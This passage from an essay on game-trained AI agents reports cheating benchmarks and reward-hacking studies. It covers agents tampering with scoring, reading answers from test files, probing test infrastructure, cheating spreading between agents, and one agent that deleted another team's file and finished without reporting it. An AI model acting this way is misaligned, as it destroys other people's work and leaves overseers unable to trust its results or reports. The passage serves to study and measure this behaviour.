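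Current results are more mixed. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The rates for some of the models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

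| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One scenario is much like the vase example. The agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. One group gave the instruction and another suffered the loss, which can happen whenever an assistant affects more than one person.

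The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% matters for the objection because the model with the lowest rate is also one of the most capable, so making a model capable does not inevitably make it chase the score. But a low rate on these tests shows only that a model stays within certain boundaries, not that it has learned what its user wants. Measured rates can also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases.

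An agent might cheat because it doesn't know something is forbidden or because it knows and does it anyway. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) helps to tell these apart. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three versions of the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions and reading the answers from the test's own files. With the strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

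Stating the rules removed about three quarters of the cheating, which suggests that much of it came from rules the models hadn't inferred, or had given little weight, until someone stated them. Missing information about the rules can't explain the rest. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, these models could read the contract but gave too little weight to the loss from breaking it.

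Cheating also carries over from task to task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents moved to a new problem and could see no record of anyone's work, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not.

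These agents learned the lesson from what they read during the experiment, without any change to their networks. But there is evidence that training can have a similar effect. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

This is the most worrying evidence for the two-stage design, because it suggests that an agent may bring from its games both its skills and the lesson that whatever the scorer accepts is fine. That lesson does little harm in chess or XLand as long as the scoring program is sound, but it is wrong in a home or an office, where people keep the score by their own judgement and can't check everything. Claim 5 therefore still describes what can happen, though the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests show that developers can make it rare, at least where they know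 what to look for.

To test the design directly, researchers could train one of two copies of a language model on a large collection of games. Both copies would then help people with an unfamiliar task, such as clearing out a late relative's house, without seeing a score. At the end, the people would judge the result, and the researchers would count the useful questions, the irreversible mistakes and the shortcuts the people would have refused if asked. The test would need to include households whose members disagree. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and researchers would learn more about the commenter's idea from it than from another record score on a game.
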